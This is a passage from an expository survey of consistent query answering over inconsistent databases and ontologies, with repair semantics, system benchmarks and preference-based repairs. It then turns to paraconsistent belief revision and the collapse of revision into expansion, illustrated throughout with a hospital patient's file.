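A relational database stores facts as rows in tables and usually has integrity constraints, which are conditions the data should meet. The most common is a primary key, a column or group of columns whose value should identify a single row.

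In *Consistent query answers in inconsistent databases* (1999), Arenas, Bertossi and Chomicki proposed a way to query a database that violates its constraints, without changing the data. A repair is a database that satisfies all the constraints and differs from the stored one as little as possible. An answer is consistent if the query returns it in every repair.

Suppose a hospital copies the two clinics' allergy entries into a table whose key is the patient number.

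| Patient | Allergic to penicillin | Asthmatic |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | yes | yes |
| 17 | no | yes |
| 18 | no | no |

Patient 17 has two rows, which violates the key. Deleting either row restores consistency, so there are two repairs. A query for asthmatic patients returns patient 17 in both repairs, so patient 17 is a consistent answer. A query for patients allergic to penicillin returns patient 17 in only one repair, so it has no consistent answers. If the hospital keeps ages in another table without conflicts, a query for everyone over 65 still returns patient 17, so the hospital can send the vaccine invitation.

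With a key constraint, the repairs are the maximal consistent subsets of the rows, so consistent answers are skeptical consequences of the data. The only difference from Rescher and Manor's approach is that they allow any sentence to be removed, whereas a database repair always keeps the constraints. With other kinds of constraint, a repair can also add rows. If every appointment must belong to a registered patient, one can repair an appointment for an unregistered patient by deleting it or by registering the patient.

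The repairs are hypothetical, and the system never replaces the stored data with one. If the hospital later finds which allergy row is wrong and deletes it, the next query uses the corrected table. Fan, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *LinCQA*, add that people can query the data immediately instead of waiting for someone to clean it. Once the data is cleaned, they can also use the consistent answers to see which of its results depended on the cleaner's choices.

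Listing all the repairs is rarely possible, because a database with two conflicting rows for each of n patients has 2ⁿ repairs. An example database in *LinCQA* has only 18 rows, but these include five pairs of conflicting rows and one group of three, which give 2⁵×3 = 96 repairs.

### Easy and hard queries

Some queries don't require looking at the repairs. In the same example database, one table gives each employee's office, and its key is the employee number. Another gives each office's manager and the year the manager started, and its key is the office. One query that works this way finds the employees who work in an office whose manager started in 2020.

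Employee 0022 has two conflicting rows, one for New York and one for Chicago, but is a consistent answer because the managers of both offices started in 2020. Employee 0034 is not a consistent answer because they work in Boston, whose manager has one row with 2020 and another with 2021. In general, an employee is a consistent answer if every office listed for them has a manager and every row for that manager gives 2020. An ordinary SQL query can check this directly on the stored tables.

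Wijsen, in *Foundations of Query Answering on Inconsistent Databases*, gives a query that looks just as simple but is coNP-complete. In hospital terms, one table lists each doctor's home ward, keyed by doctor. Another lists the doctor on each shift, keyed by ward and shift together. The query asks whether any doctor works a shift in their own home ward.

To see why this is hard, suppose every doctor has two conflicting rows, one giving North as the home ward and the other South, and every shift has three, each naming a different doctor. The answer "yes" is consistent unless some repair contains no match.

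1. A repair gives each doctor a home ward, North or South, much as one assigns true or false to a letter.
2. To avoid a match on a North shift, the repair has to pick a doctor whose home ward is South. At least one of the three doctors listed for that shift must therefore belong to South.
3. In the same way, at least one of the three doctors listed for each South shift must belong to North.

Each shift thus works like an "or" sentence with three parts, and a repair without a match exists exactly when some assignment makes all these sentences true. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-complete, even though each sentence contains only unnegated letters or only negated ones. Deciding whether every repair contains a match is therefore coNP-complete.

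If the second table lists only one doctor per ward, with the ward as its key, each ward contributes a single "or" sentence instead of one for every shift. The problem then becomes solvable in polynomial time, but no ordinary SQL query without recursion can solve it.

In *A Trichotomy in the Data Complexity of Certain Query Answering* (2015), Paraschos Koutris and Jef Wijsen proved that yes-or-no queries that look for matching rows and use each table only once fall into three classes. Each query can be answered by an SQL query on the stored data, is harder than that but still solvable in polynomial time, or is coNP-complete. Their *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace* (2018) showed that queries in the middle class need only a logarithmic amount of working memory.

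They also gave a procedure for telling which case applies. It uses a graph whose points are the query's tables. An arrow, called an attack, goes from one table to another when the choice between conflicting rows in the first affects which rows matter in the second. An SQL query suffices exactly when the graph has no cycle. In the query about employees, the choice of an employee's row determines which office to look up, but the choice of a manager's row doesn't affect which employee to consider, so the graph has no cycle.

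Wijsen points out that the classification's easy cases include, roughly, all queries that combine tables by looking up a whole primary key, by far the most common way of combining them. The query about shifts is hard because it looks up a ward without specifying the shift. For queries that use the same table more than once, such as a search for two patients with the same address, Wijsen reported in 2019 that the corresponding classification was still a conjecture.

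### Ontologies and the intersection of repairs

An ontology adds general rules to the stored facts, so a query can return facts that nobody entered. Entry 4 of the patient's file, "if over 65, due for a flu vaccine", is such a rule. DL-Lite is a family of ontology languages that limit which rules can be written, so that a program can build the relevant rules into a query and run it on an ordinary database.

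In 2010 Domenico Lembo and colleagues adapted repairs to ontologies, treating the rules as correct and looking for errors only in the facts. Under their AR semantics (for "ABox repair", the ABox being the set of facts), an answer to a query is accepted if it holds in every repair. Under the more cautious IAR semantics, the answer must follow from the intersection of the repairs, which is the set of facts they all share. AR corresponds to skeptical consequence and IAR to free consequence, except that the rules are never removed.

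*Computing and Explaining Query Answers over Inconsistent DL-Lite Knowledge Bases* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué, 2019) uses the example of Ann. In a university's data, she is listed as a postdoc, an associate professor and a full professor, and she teaches three courses and advises a student called Bob. According to the ontology, anyone who advises a student is a professor, professors and postdocs have PhDs, no postdoc is a professor, and nobody is both an associate and a full professor.

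| Repair | Facts kept besides the three courses | Professor? | Has a PhD? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | postdoc | no | yes |
| 2 | associate professor, advises Bob | yes | yes |
| 3 | full professor, advises Bob | yes | yes |

The three repairs share only the facts about Ann's courses, so IAR keeps just those. Under AR, it also follows that she has a PhD, because every repair implies it, though each for a different reason. "Ann is a professor" holds in two of the three repairs, so it follows only under credulous consequence, which this literature calls the brave semantics.

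Researchers usually measure the computation these methods need by data complexity, which is how that computation grows with the number of facts when the ontology and query are fixed. AR is coNP-complete in DL-Lite by this measure, and Bienvenu and colleagues note that it stays coNP-hard even for much simpler ontologies. IAR is in AC⁰, a very low complexity class that also contains the evaluation of ordinary SQL queries.

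For arbitrary formulas, free consequence was as hard as skeptical consequence. The gap arises in DL-Lite because, in its common versions, every minimal conflict consists of at most two facts. To check whether all the repairs share a fact, a program only has to search for another fact that contradicts it. AR remains hard because a conclusion that holds in every repair may follow from different facts in different repairs.

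In 2013, Meghyn Bienvenu and Riccardo Rosati defined two series of approximations that gradually close the gap. One starts from IAR and gains answers, and the other starts from the brave semantics and loses them.

- In the series that starts from IAR, an answer holds at level k if there are k sets of facts, each sufficient for the answer, such that every repair contains at least one of them. Level 1 is IAR. "Ann has a PhD" holds at level 2, because every repair contains either "postdoc" or "advises Bob", and each of these is sufficient.
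- In the series that starts from the brave semantics, an answer fails at level k if some consistent set of at most k facts contradicts every possible argument for it. Level 0 is the brave semantics. "Ann is a professor" fails at level 1, because the single fact that she is a postdoc contradicts all three reasons for thinking so.

Both series reach AR if k is large enough, and computing any fixed level takes only polynomial time in DL-Lite. An answer that holds at some level of the IAR series is an AR answer, and one that fails at some level of the brave series is not. Only answers that neither series settles require the slower AR computation.

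### What the systems achieve

Bienvenu, Bourgaux and Goasdoué based their CQAPri system on the simplest form of this idea. It computes the answers under the IAR and brave semantics, then encodes each answer found only under the brave semantics as a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some repair does not yield that answer. A SAT solver, a program that searches for satisfying assignments, checks each formula. The system labels answers as sure (IAR), likely (AR but not IAR) or possible (brave but not AR).

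CQAPri's developers tested it on generated data about universities, to which they added errors that a clerk might make, such as recording someone under a neighbouring job title or swapping a teacher with a course. The data covered between 1 and 100 universities, with about two million facts for 20 universities. Between 3 and 46 per cent of the facts were involved in a conflict, and the developers considered a few per cent realistic.

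Across 20 queries, AR gave no answers beyond those of IAR in 67.5 per cent of the query-dataset combinations. Classifying an answer usually took less than a millisecond on average, and never more than 7 milliseconds. Before answering any queries, the system had to find all the conflicts, which took 2 seconds for the smallest dataset and about 4 minutes for the largest and most contradictory one.

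But AR matters more for some queries than the averages suggest. With about 30 per cent of the facts in conflict, AR found all the answers to one query and IAR found none. IAR tends to miss answers that AR finds when a query is about a general category with several incompatible subcategories, as with Ann's PhD. If a hospital's clerks often confused two types of asthma, a search for asthmatic patients under IAR would miss many of them, although every record of their condition implies that they have asthma.

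*Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS* (Bienvenu and Bourgaux, 2022) also used real data. Its largest dataset contained over 8 million facts about American physicians, 2 per cent of them in conflict. For one query, IAR found 1,655 of the 1,662 AR answers (99.6 per cent). Another 77 answers were only possible.

ORBITS implements several algorithms and several ways of encoding each question for the solver, and its running time depends heavily on which are combined. For one query on the physician data, the fastest combination took 3.4 seconds to sort the answers, others took more than nine minutes, and some ran out of time or memory. Bienvenu and Bourgaux found that no combination was best for every query, and suggested running several in parallel.

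For databases with primary keys, researchers have disagreed about whether to use a solver when an SQL query would suffice. CAvSAT translates every query into a problem for a solver. In *A SAT-based System for Consistent Query Answering*, Dixit and Kolaitis (2019) reported that CAvSAT was much faster than SQL rewriting on seven queries that didn't need a solver. Three years later, Fan and colleagues reran those queries with better rewritings, and all three rewriting systems they tested were faster than CAvSAT, often by a factor of ten. The earlier result seems to have been due more to poor rewriting than to any weakness in the SQL approach.

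LinCQA rewrites a large class of yes-or-no queries so that their running time grows only in proportion to the size of the database. In one test by its developers, with a million rows per table, CAvSAT slowed down as the share of conflicting rows rose from 10 to 100 per cent, because its formulas grew. LinCQA became faster because it could discard unreliable rows early.

They also tested LinCQA on 551 million rows (400 gigabytes) from the programming site Stack Overflow, where it was the fastest system on all five queries. In the table of votes, 31 per cent of the rows violated the key they had chosen. Yet four of the queries returned the same answers as ordinary SQL, and the fifth lost only 5 of its 1,250. On artificial data with only 10 per cent of the rows in conflict, one query kept 311,573 of its 571,047 possible answers. The share of conflicting rows is therefore a poor guide to how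 many answers a user will lose. That number depends on whether the conflicts affect the columns the query uses.

### Preferences between facts

Someone who trusts one source more than another can restrict the method to the best repairs, but "best" has several meanings. Suppose fact A conflicts with B, B with C, C with D, and D with A. Suppose also that A ranks above B, and C above D. The two repairs are {A, C} and {B, D}. Replacing B and D with A and C gives a higher-ranked fact for each one lost, so only {A, C} is globally optimal. But no single fact ranks above both B and D, so {B, D} still meets a weaker standard, Pareto optimality.

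Preferences give more definite answers but require more computation. *Querying and Repairing Inconsistent Prioritized Knowledge Bases* (2020) shows that in DL-Lite even query answering under IAR becomes coNP-complete with Pareto-optimal repairs and Π₂ᵖ-complete with globally optimal ones. It is harder because checking a fact's immediate conflicts is no longer enough to determine whether all the best repairs contain that fact.

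The grounded repair takes less computation. Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues first implemented it in *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (2026). It is built from attacks between facts. When each conflict involves two facts, a fact attacks every fact it contradicts, except those ranked above it.

1. Accept every fact that nothing attacks.
2. Accept every fact whose attackers all face an attack from an accepted fact.
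3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Suppose that A contradicts B, B contradicts C, and A ranks above B, which ranks above C. Nothing attacks A, so the program accepts it. B attacks C, but A attacks B, so the program also accepts C. If two facts contradict each other and neither ranks higher, as with the two allergy entries, the program accepts neither unless an accepted fact attacks one of them. Everything in the grounded repair belongs to all the optimal repairs, so its answers hold in all of them too.

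Bienvenu and colleagues tested it with eight queries on data from the CQAPri benchmark, allowing each task 600 seconds and 8 gigabytes of memory. The data for one university contained 75,000 to 78,000 facts. The table gives results for a ranking that covered 60 to 65 per cent of the conflicts. Here, AR answers are those that hold in every optimal repair.

| Universities | Facts in conflict | Time to build grounded repair | Answers it gives | Candidates left | Further AR answers, Pareto-optimal | Candidates timed out for AR, globally optimal |
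|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 2 s | 1,524 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | about 30% | 21 s | 1,521 | 35 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 | 44% | 126 s | 1,500 | 141 | 26 | 82 |
| 5 | about 30% | 240 s | 7,982 | 224 | 37 | 96 |

Even in the most contradictory dataset, the grounded repair gave 98 per cent of the AR answers for Pareto-optimal repairs (1,500 of 1,526). The hospital would need to build this repair only once for a given set of facts, and could then run ordinary queries on it. But the program ran out of memory on larger data, including the dataset for 20 universities with about 30 per cent of the facts in conflict.

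Globally optimal repairs were much harder, as the theory predicts. In the third row, the solver ran out of time on 82 of the 141 remaining candidates and confirmed only 9. But all 26 Pareto answers must also hold for globally optimal repairs, because every globally optimal repair is Pareto-optimal. Bienvenu and colleagues therefore recommend trying the Pareto test first and using the harder one only for candidates still unconfirmed.

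### Changing the data instead

Some systems compute IAR answers by cleaning the data. *Cleaning Inconsistent Data in Temporal DL-Lite Under Best Repair Semantics* (2021) describes one, QuAC, that deletes every fact involved in a contradiction. Ordinary queries run immediately afterwards return exactly the IAR answers. However, the survey *Dealing with Inconsistency for Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2025) argues that modifying the data goes against the main purpose of inconsistency-tolerant reasoning.

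Suppose the university learns that Ann's entry as a postdoc was a mistake and removes it. If it kept the other facts, both remaining repairs include the fact that she advises Bob, so it now follows even under IAR that she is a professor. If the university ran QuAC first, it has already deleted everything except her courses, so the correction changes nothing.

Engineers who maintain ontologies also repair them permanently, and AGM contraction is a natural model for this work. But Giorgos Flouris and colleagues showed in the 2000s that in many ontology languages, no contraction operation can meet all of AGM's basic postulates, including Recovery. Almeida and Casals report that more recent work, such as a 2024 paper by Franz Baader and Renata Wassermann, connects AGM contraction with optimal repairs, which lose as little information as possible.

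An optimal repair in this sense preserves consequences instead of whole statements, so it can weaken a statement where QuAC would delete it. The university could replace the disputed facts about Ann with "Ann has a PhD", and the hospital could replace patient 17's two rows with a single note about asthma. Later queries would take little computation and would still find the PhD and the asthma. But the hospital would lose the record that someone had reported a penicillin allergy, which is information it should keep.

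Contraction has the clear advantage that it can change the rules, whereas AR and IAR always attribute contradictions to errors in the facts. If this university does let postdocs hold professorships, the rule against it is wrong, and the system will keep treating correct records as suspect until someone edits the ontology. The benchmark ontology in these tests has 875 rules stating that two categories can't overlap, and any of them could cause this kind of error.

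Leaving the data alone also means that conflicts can remain unresolved. A query about patient 17's penicillin allergy will continue to have no consistent answer unless someone orders a test. CQAPri can at least explain why an answer is missing by listing the facts that conflict with it. With a few per cent of the facts in conflict, explaining a single answer took at most a second, which would be fast enough for a doctor to see which two records disagree before prescribing.

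## Revision inside a paraconsistent logic, 1995 to 2005: why it collapsed into addition

The database systems keep contradictory data and apply classical logic inside each repair. From 1995, a few logicians instead kept AGM's belief sets, which are closed under consequence, and replaced classical logic with a paraconsistent one.

The change solves two of AGM's problems. Under Belnap's four-valued logic, the patient's file no longer implies every sentence, so its belief set differs from that of a file with two blood groups, and the receptionist can add a phone number without losing anything. One familiar drawback is that the vaccine (e) doesn't follow. The other, which took longer to notice, is that if contradictions do no harm, AGM no longer provides any reason to give up a belief.

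### AGM with four values

In *Realistic Belief Revision*, Restall and Slaney (1995) set out to show that AGM depends less on consistency than most people thought. They closed belief sets under first-degree entailment (FDE), the consequence relation of Belnap's logic, and found that the standard representation theorems still held.

Wassermann reports that to get the theorem for entrenchment, they had to drop Recovery, under which putting a removed sentence back restores everything lost with it. The theorem for remainders needs more, because it holds only if remainders no longer have to be as large as possible. A doctor who wants to stop believing one thing may then drop far more than necessary. According to Wassermann, they had no representation theorem for spheres.

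Later papers disagree about whether Restall and Slaney's contraction satisfies Recovery. Wassermann and *AGM-Like Paraconsistent Belief Change* (Testa, Coniglio and Ribeiro 2017) report that it doesn't. Tanaka writes that Restall and Slaney's spheres satisfy all the AGM postulates, and *Paraconsistent Dynamics* (Girard and Tanaka 2016) repeats this. A small example shows that Recovery can't hold in general with FDE. Suppose a doctor believes only that a patient is allergic to penicillin (a) and what follows from that, and has to stop believing that the patient is allergic to penicillin or to latex (a∨l).

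1. The doctor must drop a, because a implies a∨l.
2. What the doctor may keep are sentences of the form "a or something else", such as a∨¬l, and combinations of these.
3. In classical logic, adding a∨l back to a∨¬l gives a again. In FDE it doesn't. Let a be F and every other letter B. Then a∨l and everything the doctor kept are designated, but a is not.

So the spheres can satisfy "all" the postulates only if Recovery isn't one of them. Leaving it out is no great loss, given the problem it had in the example of Cleopatra's children.

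The consistency postulate is easier to satisfy, because logicians often state it as the requirement that, unless the input is logically false, the revised belief set must not contain every sentence. In classical logic this rules out contradictions, but in FDE a belief set can meet the requirement and still contain both a and ¬a.

Restall and Slaney also wanted a reasoner to be able to remove contradictions gradually. One way, as Wassermann explains it, is to choose a vocabulary, require the beliefs expressed in it to be consistent, and make those beliefs the hardest to give up. A clinic could start with the words for drugs and allergies and leave contradictory addresses for later. Somebody still has to choose the vocabulary, but that is much easier than deciding which clinic was right.

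### Da Costa and Bueno: give something up, or weaken the logic

In 1998, Newton da Costa and Otávio Bueno proposed using da Costa's logics C₁, C₂ and so on, each weaker than the one before, for belief revision. They claimed only that people have to reason even when their information is contradictory, not that any contradictions are true. In the AGM postulates, they replaced "consistent" with "not trivial".

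In these logics, ¬a must be true if a is false, but it may also be true if a is true. "And", "or" and "if" behave as in classical logic, so e does follow from d and "if d then e". The asthma and the vaccine therefore follow from the file, but diabetes still does not.

Some contradictions still entail every sentence in C₁. The sentence ¬(a∧¬a) expresses that a is "well-behaved", meaning that negation works classically for it, and it isn't a logical truth in C₁. A doctor can safely believe both a and ¬a, but if ¬(a∧¬a) is added, every sentence follows. A clerk could easily add it by entering the sensible-looking note "the patient is not both allergic and not allergic".

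Da Costa and Bueno let the doctor either give something up or move to C₂. In C₂, as Middelburg explains, a counts as well-behaved only if ¬(a∧¬a) is well-behaved too, and nothing in the file states that it is. A doctor who moves to C₂ has found that the file is worse than it looked, but responds by inferring less from it. The hierarchy has no end, so this response is always tempting. Wassermann notes that the proposal includes no construction for either operation, and so no way to decide between the two options.

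### Mares: rejecting is more than denying

Someone who believes that the patient isn't nine years old has ruled out that the patient is nine in classical logic, but not in a paraconsistent logic, where they might come to believe both. Edwin Mares's 2002 theory therefore gives each agent two sets of sentences, one they accept and one they reject.

The accepted set contains whatever follows from its members in a relevant logic, a kind of paraconsistent logic in which "if p then q" is a logical truth only if p and q have something to do with each other. The rejected set contains whatever implies any of its members, so a doctor who rejects "the patient has a food allergy" must also reject "the patient has a nut allergy". The two sets must not overlap, a condition Mares first called coherence and later pragmatic consistency. A doctor who accepts both a and ¬a is coherent as long as they don't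 reject anything they accept.

The two sets constrain each other when beliefs change. Before the doctor can accept a sentence they have rejected, they must stop rejecting it and everything it implies. Before they can reject a sentence they have accepted, they must stop accepting it, using remainders as in AGM. So Mares's agent can correct a mistake. After a convincing negative allergy test, the doctor rejects a and keeps ¬a.

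The theory doesn't settle when to do this. A doctor could just as coherently respond to the test by accepting ¬a alongside a. In *Liars, Lotteries, and Prefaces*, Mares (2014) later added a weaker system in which people can hold beliefs without accepting their conjunction. Mares thought this system better suited to the author who expects mistakes in their own book.

### Tanaka's spheres

Tanaka asked how much of AGM still holds if belief sets may be inconsistent. He took Grove's spheres, in which the nearest worlds where the input is true determine the revised beliefs, and rebuilt them with several paraconsistent logics.

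The first was the relevant logic B, in which prime theories replace possible worlds. A prime theory is a set of sentences that contains "p and q" whenever it contains both p and q, contains at least one of p and q whenever it contains "p or q", and contains everything that its members provably entail. It may contain both p and ¬p, or neither. The trivial theory, which contains every sentence, is also a prime theory, and including it has a drastic effect.

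1. Each sphere consists of all the prime theories that contain some particular sentence. Tanaka imposes this condition to repair an error in Grove's original proof.
2. The trivial theory contains every sentence, so it lies in every sphere, including the innermost one, which represents the current beliefs K.
3. The trivial theory also contains the input p, whatever p is. The smallest sphere with any p-theory in it is therefore always the innermost one.
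4. The new beliefs are whatever holds in all the p-theories of that sphere. These are just the consequences of K and p together, so K∗p = K+p.

Revision has become expansion, and the outer spheres, which were supposed to guide the doctor in giving up beliefs, are never used. Suppose the file has only entries 1, 3 and 4, and an allergy test comes back negative. Dalal's operator replaces a with ¬a, whereas Tanaka's doctor believes both. At least the order of the reports no longer matters, since adding p and then q gives the same result as adding q and then p.

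Revision would still collapse into addition if we excluded the trivial theory, which hardly seems a serious possibility. In Belnap's logic, we can give the value B to every letter in the file and the input, and N to some letter that appears in neither, such as the one for diabetes. All the entries and the input are then designated, but the letter for diabetes is not. So the innermost sphere would still contain a point where the input is true.

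Tanaka's system also handles the vaccine example badly. Its belief sets contain only what their members provably entail, and in B the sentence "d, and if d then e" doesn't provably entail e. So a doctor can believe that the patient is over 65, and that anyone over 65 is due for a vaccine, without believing that the patient is due for one. Tanaka considers this limit on closure harmless. It may not affect the postulates, but it could leave the patient unvaccinated. Stronger relevant logics such as R do allow the inference.

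Da Costa's weakest logic, Cω, confirms that the trivial theory doesn't cause the collapse. Its spheres consist of maximal non-trivial sets, which would yield every sentence if any further sentence were added. The trivial theory is therefore never among them, but any two sentences are still true together in at least one of these sets. The innermost sphere always contains a set in which the input is true, so revision again collapses into expansion.

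The logics Cₙ are different because they can express that a sentence is well-behaved. If K leaves open that the input is contradictory, revision still equals expansion. But if a doctor's beliefs in C₁ include both a and ¬(a∧¬a), adding ¬a would make them trivial. The innermost sphere contains no point where ¬a is true, so revision has to use a larger sphere, and the doctor has to give up a belief.

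Even then, the test may not lead the doctor to drop the mistaken belief, because that depends on how the points are ranked. The nearest points may be ones where a and ¬a are both true and a is no longer well-behaved. If so, the doctor drops ¬(a∧¬a) and keeps believing in the allergy while also believing its negation.

In Jaśkowski's discussive logic, no participant can hold p∧¬p. Some inputs therefore hold in no discussion in the innermost sphere, so revision is not always the same as expansion. If the doctor believes that every participant denies the allergy, and then somebody asserts it, the doctor has to give up the earlier belief. But if one participant asserts a and the doctor learns ¬a, the doctor just adds it, because the innermost sphere already includes discussions in which somebody else holds ¬a.

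Discussive logic also violates Superexpansion. Learning the conjunction p∧¬p yields every sentence, because nobody can hold it, while learning p and then adding ¬p yields only a disagreement.

| Logic | Does revision equal expansion? | Revision postulates that fail | Revision postulates left open | Recovery for contraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | no | none | none | holds |
| Relevant logic B | always | Consistency | none | open |
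| Cω | always | Consistency | none | open |
| Cₙ | if K leaves open that the input is contradictory | Consistency | none | holds |
| Discussive logic | not in general | Consistency, Superexpansion | Subexpansion | open |

Contraction works better than revision in a paraconsistent logic. In classical logic, a doctor who wants to stop believing a adds the nearest worlds where ¬a is true to those considered possible. Here, a may be true in those worlds too, so Tanaka instead adds points where a isn't true. The resulting operation satisfies all the contraction postulates except perhaps Recovery. In B, it can even remove logical truths, so a doctor can stop believing "allergic or not allergic".

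Tanaka gives a counterexample to Recovery for B that resembles the one about latex, but it uses a sphere that no single sentence describes, and step 1 rules out such spheres. He therefore leaves open whether Recovery holds for B. Recovery holds in Cₙ because "¬a, and a is well-behaved" means exactly that a isn't true, so the classical proof works.

In Tanaka's formulation, Consistency says that K∗p contains every sentence exactly when p is logically false. This fails with B because a reasoner who believes only p, and then learns that "if p then p" is false, still doesn't believe everything. Few people would object to that. The version of Consistency given earlier, on which a consistent input must leave consistent beliefs, also fails, and its failure matters more. When the receptionist adds a phone number to the full file, the two claims about penicillin both remain.

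Tanaka concludes that one can accommodate inconsistent beliefs by rejecting Consistency alone, and that AGM is therefore not a wholly inadequate theory for them. The table seems to support this, but the other postulates are very easy to satisfy. Even in classical logic, a reasoner who only adds inputs satisfies every AGM postulate for revision except Consistency. Inclusion and Superexpansion limit what one may believe after revision, while Vacuity and Subexpansion protect beliefs. Only Consistency requires a reasoner to give up beliefs, so satisfying the other postulates is no evidence that an operation can remove any.

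### A reasoner who only adds

Suppose a clerk mistypes a birth date, and the file records a patient of 40 as over 65 (d). When the birth certificate arrives, the doctor adds "not over 65" (¬d), but the old entry and everything derived from it remain. If the logic allows e to follow from d and the rule, the doctor still books the vaccine because of an entry that everyone in the clinic knows is wrong. Adding more documents cannot change this, because in a monotonic logic new premises never remove a conclusion. In minimally inconsistent LP, e would no longer follow, but both d and ¬d still would.

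The collapse also distorts conditional beliefs. According to the Ramsey test, a person should accept "if p then q" exactly when they would believe q after revising by p. Tanaka points out that his framework satisfies this test in general, because revision is expansion and the test therefore reduces to whether q follows from K and p. But a doctor who believes that a patient is allergic to penicillin will still believe it after adding the belief that the patient is not. By the Ramsey test, the doctor should therefore accept "if the patient is not allergic to penicillin, the patient is allergic to penicillin".

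An obvious way to get removal back is to return to the Levi identity, which removes the negation of the input and then adds the input. In FDE this does separate revision from expansion. A doctor who believes a and learns ¬a first gives up a, and adding ¬a doesn't bring it back. Tanaka reports that with relevant logics, the resulting operation violates Superexpansion as well as Consistency.

A less technical drawback is that it never allows a new contradiction about the input, though it tolerates old ones. When the second clinic's entry arrives, the doctor has to drop the first clinic's claim about penicillin, even though neither clinic is more reliable. A doctor who had revised this way from the beginning would never have had the contradictory file that paraconsistent logic was supposed to handle.

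Mares also defined revision through the Levi identity, but Girard and Tanaka doubt how far he succeeded, since some of the AGM postulates fail. Their doubt seems too strong if the question is only whether his revision differs from addition. Wassermann reports that his revision can violate Vacuity, which plain addition never does, so the two can't always give the same result.

### Priest's reply

Graham Priest answers that people have reasons other than consistency for giving up beliefs. As Girard and Tanaka present his view, someone with no evidence for choosing between p and ¬p may do best to accept both for the time being. If they then get strong enough evidence for one, rationality can require rejecting the other, even though the contradiction itself was tolerable.

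In Priest's 2001 model of belief revision, each candidate set of beliefs gets a score on each of several virtues, including explanatory power, unifying power, fruitfulness, freedom from ad hoc assumptions, and consistency. The reasoner weights and combines the scores and prefers the candidates that do best. AGM in effect gives consistency so much weight that the other virtues can never outweigh it.

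The patient's file shows how this could work with two virtues and invented numbers. Freedom from ad hoc choices counts double. Before any test, deleting either clinic's entry is arbitrary. After a negative test, there is a good reason to delete entry 1, and anyone who keeps it has to explain the test away.

| What the doctor keeps | Consistency | Not ad hoc, before the test | Total before | Not ad hoc, after the test | Total after |
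|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both entries | 2 | 9 | 20 | 4 | 10 |
| Entry 1 only (allergic) | 10 | 3 | 16 | 1 | 12 |
| Entry 2 only (not allergic) | 10 | 3 | 16 | 9 | 28 |

The doctor keeps both entries until the test and then drops entry 1, as most people would want. But the result depends on the weights. If consistency also counts double, the totals before the test are 22 for keeping both entries and 26 for keeping either one alone, so the doctor should delete an entry at once, even though there is no basis for choosing which.

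Wassermann notes that Priest's model violates every AGM postulate for revision, and that Priest thinks it should, because he wants to account for conceptual breakthroughs. Success fails because the best theory may leave out the new report. Inclusion fails because the best theory may include a hypothesis that nobody could have deduced from the old beliefs and the report. Vacuity fails because a newly available, simpler theory may drop beliefs that the report doesn't contradict.

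Priest's reply convincingly answers the charge that tolerance makes revision pointless, but it is much less useful as a method. There is no agreed way to measure fruitfulness or weigh it against consistency, and without any of the postulates, nothing limits how a reasoner may change beliefs about asthma after a test for penicillin allergy. The reply requires an operation between the Levi identity, which always removes the negation of the input, and Tanaka's spheres for B and Cω, which never remove anything. This operation would remove a belief when the evidence warrants it and otherwise leave the contradiction alone. In 2016, Girard and Tanaka still considered it an open problem to define a revision distinct from expansion in a paraconsistent logic. They solved it by revising a ranking of worlds instead of a set of sentences.

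## How revision was separated from addition, 2016 to the present

In Tanaka's spheres for the logics B and Cω, revision was the same as addition because the innermost sphere always contained a point where the new information was true. Girard and Tanaka avoid this by allowing models that omit such points or rank them as implausible.

### Ranking three-valued worlds

In their system, a world gives each letter one of LP's values, T, B or F, and a plausibility order ranks the worlds. The reasoner believes a sentence if it is designated (T or B) in all the most plausible worlds. There are two ways to revise by an input:

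- Radical revision deletes every world where the input is F.
- Moderate revision keeps every world but moves those where the input is designated above those where it is F. The order within each group stays the same.

Their example has two letters and three worlds. Here p can stand for "over 65" and q for "due for a flu vaccine".

| World | p | q | Before learning p | After learning p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
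| 1 | F | F | most plausible | least plausible |
| 2 | T | T | less plausible | most plausible |
| 3 | B | T | less plausible | most plausible |

At first the doctor's beliefs depend only on world 1, so the doctor believes ¬p and ¬q. Moderate revision by p ranks worlds 2 and 3 highest. Since q is T in both, the doctor now believes q and no longer believes ¬q. Addition never removes a belief, so moderate revision is not addition. Radical revision has the same effect here, because it deletes world 1.

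The result depends on the ranking. Suppose we add a fourth world, with p = B and q = F, and make it as plausible as world 1. The doctor's initial beliefs stay the same, but p is now designated in one of the most plausible worlds. On learning p, the doctor therefore believes whatever holds in that world, namely p, ¬p and ¬q, which is also what addition gives. Girard and Tanaka describe their work as a possibility result. It shows that revision can differ from addition, but it includes no rule for how plausible a contradictory world should be.

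The system also has trouble with the mistyped birth date from the previous section. Suppose the doctor has learned p in the three-world example, and a birth certificate then shows that the patient is not over 65. Worlds 1 and 3 both make ¬p designated, and world 3 is now more plausible than world 1. So after moderate revision the doctor believes both p and ¬p, and still books the vaccine. Under radical revision, the doctor can never stop believing p, because every world that survived the first revision makes p designated.

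Girard and Tanaka also show how to translate statements about what someone will believe after a revision into statements about what they believe beforehand. LP is too weak for this because it cannot define the conditional p⊃q, which has the same truth table as the statement "after radical revision by p, q holds". Once they add the conditional, the translation works for both kinds of revision.

### Marking sentences as consistent

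Testa and colleagues use logics of formal inconsistency, in which ∘a means "a is consistent". In these logics, a and ¬a together do not imply every sentence, but a, ¬a and ∘a do. The most basic one, mbC, combines this restricted form of explosion with the classical rules for "and", "or" and "if" and the law that "a or ¬a" is always true.

In mbC, the patient's file implies a, ¬a, c and d, and also e, because "if" behaves classically. In da Costa's C₁, the clerk's note "not both allergic and not allergic" made the file trivial because ∘a is an abbreviation for ¬(a∧¬a). In mbC, ∘a is a separate sentence that doesn't follow from the note, so the note doesn't make the file trivial.

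Consistency statements also restore inferences that LP blocks. In mbC, we cannot infer "drug Y" from "drug X or drug Y" and "not drug X", because the claim about X might be contradictory. If we add that the claim about X is consistent, "drug Y" follows. Every classical inference becomes valid in mbC once we mark the right sentences as consistent.

The logic has a second negation, ∼. The sentence ∼a means "if a, then everything", and ∼ behaves exactly like classical negation. It is stronger than ¬, so ∼a implies ¬a but not the reverse.

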